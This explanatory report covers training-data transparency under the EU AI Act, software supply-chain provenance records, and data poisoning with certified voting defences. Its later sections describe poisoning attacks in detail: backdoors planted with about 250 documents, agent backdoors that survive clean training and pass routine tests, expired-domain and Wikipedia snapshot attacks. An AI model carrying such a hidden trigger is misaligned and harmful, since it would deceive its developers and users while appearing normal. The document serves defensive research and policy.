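*Apertus v1.5* (2026) is a later assessment from the same team, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work. The Swiss developers had ticked "yes" to using web crawlers but left out the details. That section scored about 2% for transparency, and the whole summary fell to a C and a C+. The same section scored 100% in the lab's assessment of the first Apertus summary, where the crawler questions did not apply. Falsely answering "no" would therefore have earned the developers a better grade than truthfully answering "yes" without the details.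 By December the lab had raised the newer summary's grades to B+ and A+.

Blankvoort and colleagues advise developers to follow the template exactly, publish under its official title, mark fields that do not apply, and put the information in the summary itself instead of behind links. They ask the AI Office for more structured questions, better guidance on each field, a link from every modified model to the summary of its base model, and a single public portal for all summaries. They also want the office to test the template with its intended readers, and acknowledge that they have not yet tested their own scoring this way. These changes would make summaries easier to find and compare, but would not give readers evidence that the answers are true.

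### From five documents to eighty

The number of summaries grew quickly once the Commission could impose fines. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that some smaller developers had been forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant to share information, including the summary (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August, five days after the enforcement powers began. Its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 by 2 December, and the lab had graded 64 of them.

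The tracker also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which the lab found none, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. This count is preliminary, partly because developers disagree about when a new version needs its own summary. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, while Anthropic usually publishes a summary for each model.

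| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | B+ | C+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

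Part of the gap comes from differences between the models. Pleias trained its two models on fewer than 200 billion tokens from SYNTH, its own synthetic dataset (Pleias, *SYNTH*), so it had little to describe. Apertus is a fairer comparison with GPT-6 Astra. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) gives 17 trillion tokens of text for Apertus 1.5, which puts the two in the same size range. A developer can evidently document a very large collection in detail if all of it comes from public datasets.

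Enforcement has had much less effect on quality than on quantity. OpenAI got the same two grades, a C+ and a D+, for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### Two summaries, line by line

OpenAI dated its summary for GPT-6 Astra 2 September 2026. The Swiss summary below is the version of 17 July.

| Line of the template | GPT-6 Astra | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
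| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, with no dates or versions | 18 named datasets, with links and licences |
| Other public datasets | A general description | A link to a full list for pretraining |
| Licensed data | Neither "yes" nor "no" but "Other" | None |
| Private data from third parties | Data from "a diverse set of domains and contexts" | None |
| Crawlers | GPTBot | "Yes", without a name |
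| Main domains crawled | Types of site, such as patent repositories and legal resources | Blank |
| User data | ChatGPT and Codex, subject to settings and opt-outs | None |
| Synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialised models | "Yes", without details |
| Opt-outs | GPTBot respects robots.txt | Removal of sites that opted out, including from older crawls |
| Illegal content | Measures that "may include" filters and classifiers | A classifier for toxic text, with a link to the data that trained it |

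A novelist who reads OpenAI's answers cannot find out whether her book was in the data. Common Crawl publishes its archive in dated releases, but OpenAI's answers omit the dates, so she does not know which releases to search. She also cannot tell whether her publisher sold OpenAI a licence. The Swiss institute's form offers only "yes" and "no" for licensing agreements, but OpenAI's form has a third box, which OpenAI ticked before describing "broad partnerships" that may include access to private archives. If she runs a website, she can search its logs for GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, and see whether it obeyed her robots.txt file. OpenAI also publishes the crawler's IP addresses, which helps her distinguish it from an imitator.

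She would do little better with Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says that part of the data comes from "acquired physical texts", presumably printed books, but does not name them. In the field for the most relevant domain names, it describes several kinds of site and adds that the data includes addresses ending in .com, .org and .net.

For Apertus, the novelist can download the named datasets and search them for her website or a sentence from her book. She can also see that the institute removed text from sites that had opted out of AI crawling as of January 2025, and that it reused that list for the new model, whose pretraining data runs to April 2026. If she opted out in the summer of 2025, her pages may still be in the data. A photographer can learn that the institute kept image sources it had never checked for opt-outs.

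During Apertus's training, the institute excluded about one token in fifty from the prediction task, and it claims that this stops the model from reproducing passages of more than 50 tokens word for word. Because the model has open weights, the novelist can also test this claim by giving it the opening of a passage from one of the datasets and checking how much of the rest it reproduces exactly.

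A security auditor wants to know whether anyone planted harmful examples in the data. The template has no questions about tampering. From OpenAI's summary she can list the routes an attacker might use, but she cannot inspect any of them: public web pages, private datasets from partners, conversations with ChatGPT, and examples written by outside vendors. With Apertus she can scan the datasets for suspicious text and read the filtering code, although the institute had not yet released the version 1.5 code for text. But the summary contains no hashes, so she cannot use it to confirm that the files she downloads today are the ones the institute used.

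A regulator can find omissions in both documents just by reading them. The template requires the names of the most heavily crawled domains, and neither developer gives any. OpenAI's dates also need explaining. It says its crawled data starts in about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, but the only crawler it names is its own, so someone else must have collected the earliest pages. The synthetic data is also hard to trace, because OpenAI names GPT-5.6 as a source without specifying which version. The lab has found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for Sol or Terra.

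To find out whether the answers are true, the regulator would have to use its legal powers to ask for more.

### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office used those powers for the first time on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, describes a document titled "Simple request for information", which he found more complex than its title suggests. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, which covers their additional safety duties. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not identify the companies (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

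The fullest account of the copyright requests is *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, so it deserves some caution. According to the article, the Commission wrote to more than thirty developers and sent its questions on copyright and transparency especially to those that had neither joined voluntary talks with the AI Office nor published summaries. If this is right, the office began with missing summaries rather than vague ones. That order is reasonable, but it puts little pressure on a company that has filled in the form badly. OpenAI completed its GPT-6 Astra summary nine days after the requests went out and still left out the domain names.

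On 7 August, Euractiv ran a story headlined "AI labs at odds with EU over half-hearted data disclosures", which drew on work by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), posted the same day, accused most developers of trying to "box-tick their way out" of their obligations. The lab had found no developer that named the websites it crawled, and Mistral had not even named its crawler. The lab also objected to wording such as Microsoft's, that it "may" use a certain filter, because readers can't tell whether the company used it. According to the lab, which cites Euractiv, the AI Office is now investigating compliance with the summary duty.

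Mätzler reports that the office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel may be more useful than the letters for checking summaries, because an employee who prepared the data would know if the company had left out a source, which an official probably couldn't tell from the company's reply.

### Why the summaries are so general

In January, Google and OpenAI told Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required. That excuse no longer holds, but developers have better arguments, including that the template itself encourages general answers. *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, by three lawyers at William Fry (Scannell, Moore and Keaveny, 2025), describes the template as offering aggregate transparency rather than detailed precision. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes it for the same lack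 of detail. The group had proposed exact figures for the size and composition of datasets, but the AI Office settled for broad ranges.

The Dublin grades are also stricter than the law. The researchers count optional fields as mandatory to reward developers who volunteer more, so a company that does only what the template requires loses marks. A C therefore does not prove a breach. The missing domain names are harder to defend because the template requires them, but the developers have a partial excuse. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of the requirement soon after the template came out.

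Developers also regard their choice of data as a trade secret. The Swiss institute could publish its sources partly because it had no private suppliers to protect and no lead over competitors to lose. Another reason for secrecy is security, since attackers could use a precise list of sources to choose which websites to poison. This argument seems right for obscure sites that supply a lot of text on a narrow subject. It is weaker for the largest sites, which an attacker could guess, and secrecy also keeps honest researchers from finding poisoned pages. A list of domains would also help people who want to sue developers. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 over alleged scraping of its users' comments. Developers therefore have a reason to withhold such evidence, but one purpose of the summary is to help rightsholders enforce their rights.

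A vague answer is still uninformative despite these arguments. Suppose Larkfield fills in every field and describes its books as "a broad range of published works in many languages". That description would be true whether Larkfield bought the books from publishers or downloaded them from a pirate library. The summary would be complete in form, and the AI Office might accept it, but a novelist or any other outsider could discover nothing that would contradict the description.

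A statement is testable only if it rules something out. The Swiss institute's statement that it used FineWeb-2 does so to some extent, because anyone can inspect that dataset. But a novelist who searches every dataset on the institute's list and doesn't find her book still has to trust the institute that the list is complete.

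## Provenance records and software supply-chain standards

Companies that buy software have long had to trust somebody else's list of what it contains. A modern program consists largely of code that other people wrote, and the buyer usually receives it in a form that few people can read. Software makers have therefore developed standard records of what goes into a product and how they built it, and several governments now want AI developers to keep similar records for training data. Such records can make it much easier to check claims about where data came from and whether it has been altered, but they are less useful for checking whether anything has been left out.

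### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, including components nested inside others. SBOMs are mainly useful when researchers find a flaw in a popular code library, because a company with good lists can quickly find out which of its products contain that library. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the agency wrote with partners in more than a dozen countries, sets a baseline. For each component, the list should give the name, version, producer, licence, identifiers, hash and relationship to other components. The SBOM's author should also sign it.

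CISA wants recipients to be able to conclude that a new flaw does not affect them if the flawed component is missing from the list, which works only if the list is complete. A novelist who wants to conclude that her book was not used in training needs a complete list of training data for the same reason. The 2021 version of the guidance required only the top-level components, because the tools of the time could do little more. The 2026 version covers all components, however deeply nested. Authors should also state whether they do not know a missing detail or are withholding it. A similar rule for the EU's public summaries would make it harder for a developer to answer a yes-or-no question about licences with "Other".

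A signed list can still be incomplete, and CISA leaves completeness outside the scope of its baseline. CISA suggests that recipients use binary analysis tools, which examine the finished program for components that the list omits. These tools work because a library's code is physically present in the program, whereas a novel in the training data leaves only small adjustments spread across billions of weights. The baseline also lets list authors leave out files that are not code, so an AI company could meet it without listing any training data.

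### Signed build records

A list of components does not show how they became the finished product. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders broke into the software company's build platform, the machines that turn source code into a working program. They added malicious code during each build, so reviewers could not have found it by reading the company's source code.

in-toto, an open framework for securing software supply chains, addresses this by recording each step of production. Whoever performs a step, whether a person or a machine, signs a statement containing the hashes of the files that went in and the files that came out. The project's owner also signs a plan that specifies the steps and who may perform them. A verifier checks that the right party signed each statement and that the files leaving one step are the files entering the next. If somebody swaps a file between steps, the hashes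 no longer match. However, a party that controls a step can still sign a false statement about it.

SLSA recommends in-toto's format and specifies what the build statements must contain. Its levels differ mainly in how hard the statements are to forge.

| Build level | What the software producer does | What a customer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | Supplies a record of how it built the package | Which source and process the producer reports; useful for catching mistakes, but trivial to forge |
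| L2 | Uses a hosted build platform that signs the record itself | Nobody altered the package after the build, unless they mounted a deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| L3 | Uses a hardened platform that isolates builds from each other and from the signing key | Nobody tampered with the build, unless they exploited a flaw beyond the abilities of most attackers |

No SLSA level guarantees a complete list of inputs. SLSA requires only a "best-effort" record of dependencies, and each level covers a single build, so a Level 3 product can contain Level 0 components. An early draft had a fourth level, which required a full list of dependencies and "hermetic" builds that cannot use anything undeclared, the software equivalent of guaranteeing that a training data record is complete. Version 1.2 mentions these requirements only as possible future additions. Software builds are usually far cheaper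 to repeat than training runs, so regulators should not expect an equivalent guarantee for training data to be easy.

The levels also provide somewhat less assurance when a frontier developer applies them to itself. Level 2 improves on Level 1 because the platform signs the record, and the platform often belongs to another company. Larkfield, the fictional developer, processes its data on machines it controls. A signature from its data pipeline could stop one employee from quietly changing a file, but an outsider would still be relying on Larkfield's own signature.

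### Extending the records to AI

The two most widely used SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, both have fields for datasets. In SPDX, a developer can record a dataset's type, size, collection method, preprocessing and known biases, and can link a model to the data it was trained on. CycloneDX treats datasets as components and has fields for who owns them and who is responsible for managing them. Neither format requires anyone to fill in these fields.

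Governments have begun to specify what the fields should contain. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published guidance on SBOMs for AI that lists ten elements for datasets: name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependencies and licence. The provenance element covers the sources, the collection method, the cleaning and labelling steps and, for synthetic data, how the developer generated it. A completed list would be far more informative than most of the EU summaries, which contain no hashes. But the guidance is voluntary, and it does not fit very large collections well. It describes the dataset hash as a hash of "the dataset file", although a frontier developer's data is spread over many files and changes between stages. It also has a field for the algorithm used to hash a model but none for the one used to hash a dataset,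 which a verifier would need to repeat the calculation.

In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) object that "minimum elements" cannot serve as a minimum if nobody has to provide them. They also consider some of the elements too open-ended for companies to apply consistently. Their own starting list for datasets includes a name, a version or date, a location, a hash or similar identifier, the sensitivity of the data, the licence, the supplier and the creator.

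Friedman and Leiserson expect much more trouble with the data's original sources, the earlier datasets it derives from, its country of origin and how it was processed. These details are hard to record in a standard way, and the largest commercial developers often treat them as trade secrets, but they are also what a regulator would most want. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields anyway and have suppliers mark the gaps explicitly. That seems sensible, since a regulator can follow up a declared gap more easily than a vague description.

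Model signing applies the same tools to the finished weights. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, supports software that hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes and signs the list. Someone who downloads the model can then check that it is the version its developer released. The signature does not reveal what data the developer used, and customers who only use the model online cannot check it because they never receive the files.

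NIST extended its secure software framework to generative AI in a 2024 profile, Special Publication 800-218A. The profile recommends that developers track the provenance of their training data where known, document which data has no known provenance, and analyse data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it. Documenting unknown provenance is especially useful for web data, much of which has an address but no identifiable author. The profile does not specify how thorough the analysis should be.

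Other standards aim to keep a description attached to a dataset as it passes between organisations. Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a common format for dataset descriptions that search engines and training software can read, with fields for the licence and a hash of each file. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has published standards for describing a dataset's source, history and permitted uses. These descriptions depend on the people who write them for their accuracy, and they are easily lost when somebody copies the data without them.

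### One crawl file, from the web to the hash tree

Suppose Larkfield's crawler saves 30,000 web pages in one file. A careful provenance record would follow that file through six steps.

1. **Collection.** The crawler records the address and time of each page, hashes the page as it arrives, and then hashes the whole file. Larkfield signs the record.
2. **Filtering.** A program removes spam, error messages and other poor text, leaving 9,000 pages. Larkfield records the hashes of the input file, the program, its settings and the output file.
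3. **Deduplication.** Another program compares those pages with the rest of the collection and drops 4,000 copies. Since the result depends on every other file, Larkfield also has to record a hash for the whole collection.
4. **Mixing.** Larkfield selects 3,000 of the remaining 5,000 pages for its new model and decides to use 500 of them twice. It records the selection rule and the random seed, the starting number that makes a random choice repeatable.
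5. **Hash tree.** Each selected page becomes an entry containing its hash, its address, its licence if known and the number of times Larkfield plans to use it. Larkfield combines these with the entries from all its other files and calculates the root.
6. **Publication.** Before training starts, Larkfield publishes the root and the name of the planned model in a public log that it cannot edit.

The hashes take up little space. A common type is 32 bytes long, so the hashes for ten billion documents take up about 320 gigabytes, compared with roughly 60 terabytes for 15 trillion tokens of text. Keeping the raw crawl files costs more, because filtering discards most of what the crawler collects. But if Larkfield deletes them, nobody can recheck the first steps.

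Two years later, a regulator asks about one page. Larkfield produces the page's entry and the about 34 neighbouring hashes that connect it to the root. The regulator hashes these together and confirms that the result matches the published root. She can then follow the signed records back to the original crawl file. If Larkfield has kept that file, she can run the filter on it and compare the output's hash with the recorded one. This last check requires a filter that always gives the same output for the same input.

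This is strong evidence that the manifest has not been altered. If Larkfield deleted a book from it after the author complained, the root would no longer match. The root does not establish that Larkfield trained the model on these files, which would require a proof of training data.

The evidence of origin is weaker, because the first record is only Larkfield's statement that a page came from a certain address on a certain day. Websites do not normally sign their pages in a way that lets a third party confirm this later. A dishonest developer could copy a chapter from a pirate library and log it as a post on an obscure blog. The regulator might expose the lie by checking an independent web archive, but only if the archive saved a copy of the blog at about the right time. Licensed data is easier to verify, because the publisher can sign the files it delivers. Larkfield's record then has to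 match the publisher's, and the publisher has its own reasons to keep accurate accounts.

The tree provides almost no evidence of completeness, since it covers only what Larkfield chose to enter. Larkfield could publish several roots before training and later present whichever one looked best, so a regulator should accept only one root for each stage of training. Larkfield would also have to publish more roots during training to cover data that the model generates along the way.

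*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* proposes binding each source's licence and a running count of its use to the manifest. Larkfield could then promise a publisher that the publisher's articles would make up no more than 2% of a training stage, and someone could check the count. The check would still depend on Larkfield labelling the articles correctly.

### Web pages that change

Some large datasets contain only links. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million image addresses with captions, and anyone who wants to train on the images must download them. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an outsider can therefore change the data after the dataset has been compiled. Web domains expire when their owners stop paying, and the next owner controls what later users download from those addresses. The researchers estimated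 that control over 0.01% of LAION-400M would have cost $60.

To measure how many people were exposed, they also bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and counted the requests. Over six months they identified more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a separate experiment on their own machines, they replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of attempts. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that anyone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

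The compilers close this gap by hashing each image when they first download it and publishing the hash beside the link. Later users hash the file they receive and discard it if the two hashes differ. An attacker who buys the domain can then no longer insert anything into the data.

Compilers have to take the hash early, however. COYO-700M, another list of image links, took nearly a year to collect. Carlini and colleagues found that on the day of its release, 0.1% of the images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000. If the compilers had downloaded the images again and hashed them that day, they might have given valid hashes to an attacker's images.

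Checking hashes can also discard a lot of good data. The researchers had the original files for a set of 3.3 million images from 2018. Five years later, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many of the rest had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures, but an ordinary hash cannot distinguish a resized photograph from a malicious one. A user who enforced the check would have discarded about 62% of the images that were still available. More tolerant hashes exist, but attackers can design images to get past them. Larkfield avoids the problem for pages from its own crawler because it stores copies and never has to download the pages again. Compilers of public datasets often cannot distribute copies because of cost, privacy or copyright.

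A hash cannot show that a page was already bad when the crawler first collected it. Wikipedia's volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and a harmful edit that is live when a snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimated that well-timed edits could have reached 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot, although they expected limits on rapid editing to prevent an attack on that scale. The hashes would still match, because every developer who downloaded the snapshot would have the same poisoned articles.

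The best defence in that case is for Wikipedia to hold each snapshot back and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime, as the researchers suggest. By their figures, extending the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. This works because Wikipedia has moderators, whereas the web as a whole has nobody to make the corrections and no earlier version that everyone agrees is clean.

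Larkfield's manifest would still be useful once somebody had identified a poisoned page. Engineers could look up the page's address, find every model whose declared data included it, and inspect other pages from the same site. Software companies use an SBOM in the same way when they learn of a flaw in a library. Repairing a model already trained on the page is likely to be much harder than updating the library.

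### How good the records are in practice

Software makers have better tools for this work than AI developers do, but their component lists still have gaps. *On the Correctness of Metadata-Based SBOM Generation* (Yu, Song et al., 2024) tested four popular generators of software bills of materials (SBOMs) on thousands of open-source projects. The generators often disagreed, and all four missed components. The paper also showed that an attacker could exploit the disagreements to hide a malicious package from the list. The tools made these errors on readable code, when no company was trying to conceal anything.

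Records for datasets appear to be worse. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and lawyers, traced the licences of more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly for fine-tuning, back to their creators. In 2023 it reported that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of the datasets and had error rates above 50%, often listing looser terms than the creator had chosen. A developer who copied the licence field from such a site into a manifest would copy any errors too, and the hash tree would preserve them. The audit covered published datasets that people had deliberately assembled. Ordinary web pages, which make up most pretraining data, seldom have a clear licence.

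Users also fail to check accurate records. Two older face datasets in the study by Carlini and colleagues came with hashes for their images, but of the six most popular download programs for each dataset, only one checked them. After hearing from the researchers, the creators of six datasets added hashes, and the researchers built a hash check into the most popular download tool. But three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes. A legal duty to keep hashes would therefore achieve little unless it also specified who must check them and when.

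### The American attestation

The United States has already tried making software suppliers sign a statement about their practices. A May 2021 presidential order led NIST to publish a framework for secure software development, and White House memos in 2022 and 2023 directed agencies to obtain suppliers' statements that they followed NIST's guidance (Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach*, 2026). The White House approved a standard form for these statements in March 2024 (MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden Era Software Security Requirements*).

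On that form, the chief executive or an authorised delegate attested that the company:

- built its software in secure environments;
- made a good-faith effort to keep its source code supply chain trustworthy;
- maintained provenance for its own code and third-party components "to the greatest extent feasible";
- checked for vulnerabilities and had a process for dealing with them.

A wilfully false statement could be a crime. But a supplier did not normally have to submit evidence with the form, and the qualifier on provenance would have made a false statement hard to prove. An AI developer could sign a similar sentence about its training data while keeping very poor records, because it could argue that better records were not feasible.

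In January 2025, President Biden ordered officials to write the requirement into federal procurement rules and to check a sample of the statements against evidence from suppliers. The Trump administration withdrew the plan to put the form into those rules, which many in the industry took as a sign of disapproval (Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026)). On 23 January 2026, White House budget director Russell Vought ended the mandate. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), he called the requirements "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of security. Agencies may still use the form and may require suppliers to provide an SBOM on request, but they must keep a complete inventory of their own software and hardware.

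Not everyone in the industry agreed that the attestation was a burden. Lipner, who directs the software security association SAFECode, writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that SAFECode did not find it especially burdensome and was mainly concerned that the form covered only some of NIST's recommended practices. He adds that almost any company with a mature security programme would meet NIST's framework anyway. If he is right, the form added little work for good suppliers and changed little about how they worked, while a careless supplier could sign it too. "Unproven" is a fair description, but the government had not yet begun the checks that might have shown whether the statements were worth anything.

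The requirement was also easy to cancel because it rested on executive memos, which a two-page memo could undo. A statutory duty would be more durable, but it would still need more precise wording than the American form had. Friedman and Leiserson warn that self-attestation to deliberately vague requirements may not give companies enough reason to collect and keep the data. They think contract law and false-claims law can discourage lying if the requirements are clear.

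One of their suggestions is to make suppliers answer specific questions about what is in their products. They cite a US law that requires government contractors to certify that they do not use components from three named Chinese companies. For training data, a regulator could give Larkfield the hashes of a known pirate collection and ask whether any of those files entered its training pipeline. Larkfield could still lie, but a "no" would be clearly false if an employee or a court later produced the files. The regulator would also need to ask about the titles, because hashes match only exact copies.

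### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is a statute that covers "products with digital elements", from smart doorbells to operating systems, regardless of who buys them. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. As CISA notes, manufacturers must include an SBOM in a product's technical documentation. It must be machine-readable and cover at least the top-level components, which is less than CISA's new baseline. Manufacturers do not have to publish the SBOM but must show it to the authorities on a reasoned request. Breaking the essential security requirements, which include the SBOM, can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

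This kind of confidential access would also suit a training data manifest, but the Act does not require one. It defines an SBOM as a record of the components in a product's software, and Larkfield could reasonably argue that training data is an input to the model and not a component of the product. If Larkfield sold a desktop program that included its model, it would have to list the code libraries that run the model, but probably none of the books used to train it.

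## Data poisoning and mathematical bounds on its effect

A provenance record helps Larkfield trace a poisoned page only after somebody has found the page. Some researchers have therefore tried a different kind of guarantee, in which they assume that some of the data may be bad and put a mathematical limit on its effect. The limit depends on the poisoning budget, usually written k, which is the number of training examples an attacker is assumed to be able to change.

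### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data in a pretraining attack as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens of planted text. If attacks needed a fixed share, large models would be safer than small ones, because attackers would have to write more text as training datasets grew.

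Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays nearly constant as the training dataset grows. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size of model on about 20 tokens of data per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a training budget. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and ran every combination of model size, dataset size and number of poisoned documents three times.

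The backdoor was designed to be harmless, making a poisoned model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The team measured success by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is, and counted the attack as working if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. That share was more than 20 times smaller than the smallest model's 0.0035%, but the attack worked about equally well on both.

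One likely reason is that two effects roughly cancel out. A larger model sees more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example. The pattern held in other settings. When Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter open model to switch from English to German after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. They also poisoned the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B so that it would comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

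These results have limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the team chose it partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning. When they continued training the German-switching model on clean data, its backdoor slowly weakened. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later stages that turn a raw model into a product.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this a year later in a follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor, which made the agent issue a command of the attacker's choosing, survived every later stage. In the most effective version of the attack, the largest agent issued the command at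 least once in 32 attempts on about 93% of the test prompts, compared with 13% for the smallest. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would not have noticed the backdoor.

Hu and colleagues also tested the attack with far fewer poisoned documents. With 2,500, a less effective version still worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. That is a far weaker effect than in the gibberish experiments, which used only 250 documents. The number an attacker needs therefore depends on what the attacker wants the model to do and on how much training follows, and a regulator could not treat 249 planted documents as safe.

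An attacker who only wants to make a model worse has a harder task than one who plants a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much perplexity on clean text increases as the poisoned share of the training data grows. Their results fit a power law, Δ ≈ C·sᵃ, where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, s is the poisoned share, and C and a vary with the model's size and the length of training. General damage depends on the share of bad data, and developers can see it in routine tests. Backdoors need few documents and don't change routine test results, so a mathematical bound is much more valuable against them.

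### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives the best-developed bound. Suppose a developer wants a spam filter that an outsider cannot easily corrupt. It splits its training emails into S parts, using a rule that depends only on each email's content, such as its hash, and trains a separate model on each part. When a new email arrives, all S models classify it, and the filter returns the most common answer.

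Each training email belongs to exactly one part, so a planted email can corrupt at most one model. The method assumes the worst case, that a single planted email lets the attacker dictate that model's vote, so the corrupted model doesn't have to be identified.

The attacker's best move is to turn a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up, which shortens the lead by two. With k changes, the attacker can shorten it by at most 2k, so the answer is safe against k changes if the lead is at least 2k + 1. If 15 of 20 models vote "spam" and 5 vote "not spam", the lead is 10. The vote then certifies k = 4, because "spam" would still win 11 to 9 if four models were corrupted. Five corrupted models would tie the vote at 10 to 10, and the outcome would depend on how Larkfield breaks ties.

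The guarantee depends on how Larkfield splits the emails. If it assigned them to parts in order of arrival, one inserted email would shift all the later ones into different parts and could affect every model. Training must also be repeatable, so Larkfield has to fix the order of the examples and the random seed. Levine and Feizi count adding or removing an example as one change and rewriting one as two, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts. A certificate for k = 4 therefore covers four planted emails but only two rewritten ones.

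The certificate holds even if the training data has already been poisoned. It covers every dataset within k changes of the one Larkfield has. If an attacker has planted four emails, the clean dataset is among those covered, so the answer is the same as it would have been without the attack. *Deep Partition Aggregation* was designed for changes to the training data, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection extends to backdoors, in which the attacker also puts a trigger in the input. This holds only if the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

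The certificate does not establish that the answer is right. Fifteen models can agree on a wrong answer, and the certificate then guarantees only that an attacker with a budget of four could not have changed it.

The number of changes to the training data that the method can certify against depends heavily on the task. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions for handwritten digits, but against only nine for a standard set of small colour photographs. A model can learn to recognise digits from a few examples, so the data can be split into many parts without ruining the individual models. Photographs need more examples per model, which leaves fewer models to vote.

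This trade-off may be unavoidable. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get an answer right, no defence with N examples in total can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned ones. The intuition is that if one in every n examples is poisoned, any n examples will probably include a poisoned one. They proved the conjecture for several simplified problems but not in general. If it is true, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and the main way to improve it is to find models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues did this for two image datasets by training each model on altered copies of its images, which doubled the certified budget on one dataset and tripled it on the other with no loss of accuracy.

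### From labels to sentences

A spam filter has two possible answers, whereas a language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens, and each token it writes affects the ones after it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, adapted the voting method to text. They distinguish two properties:

- stability, which means that no attacker with budget k can change any token of the output;
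- validity, which means that no attacker with budget k can make the model produce a particular harmful output.

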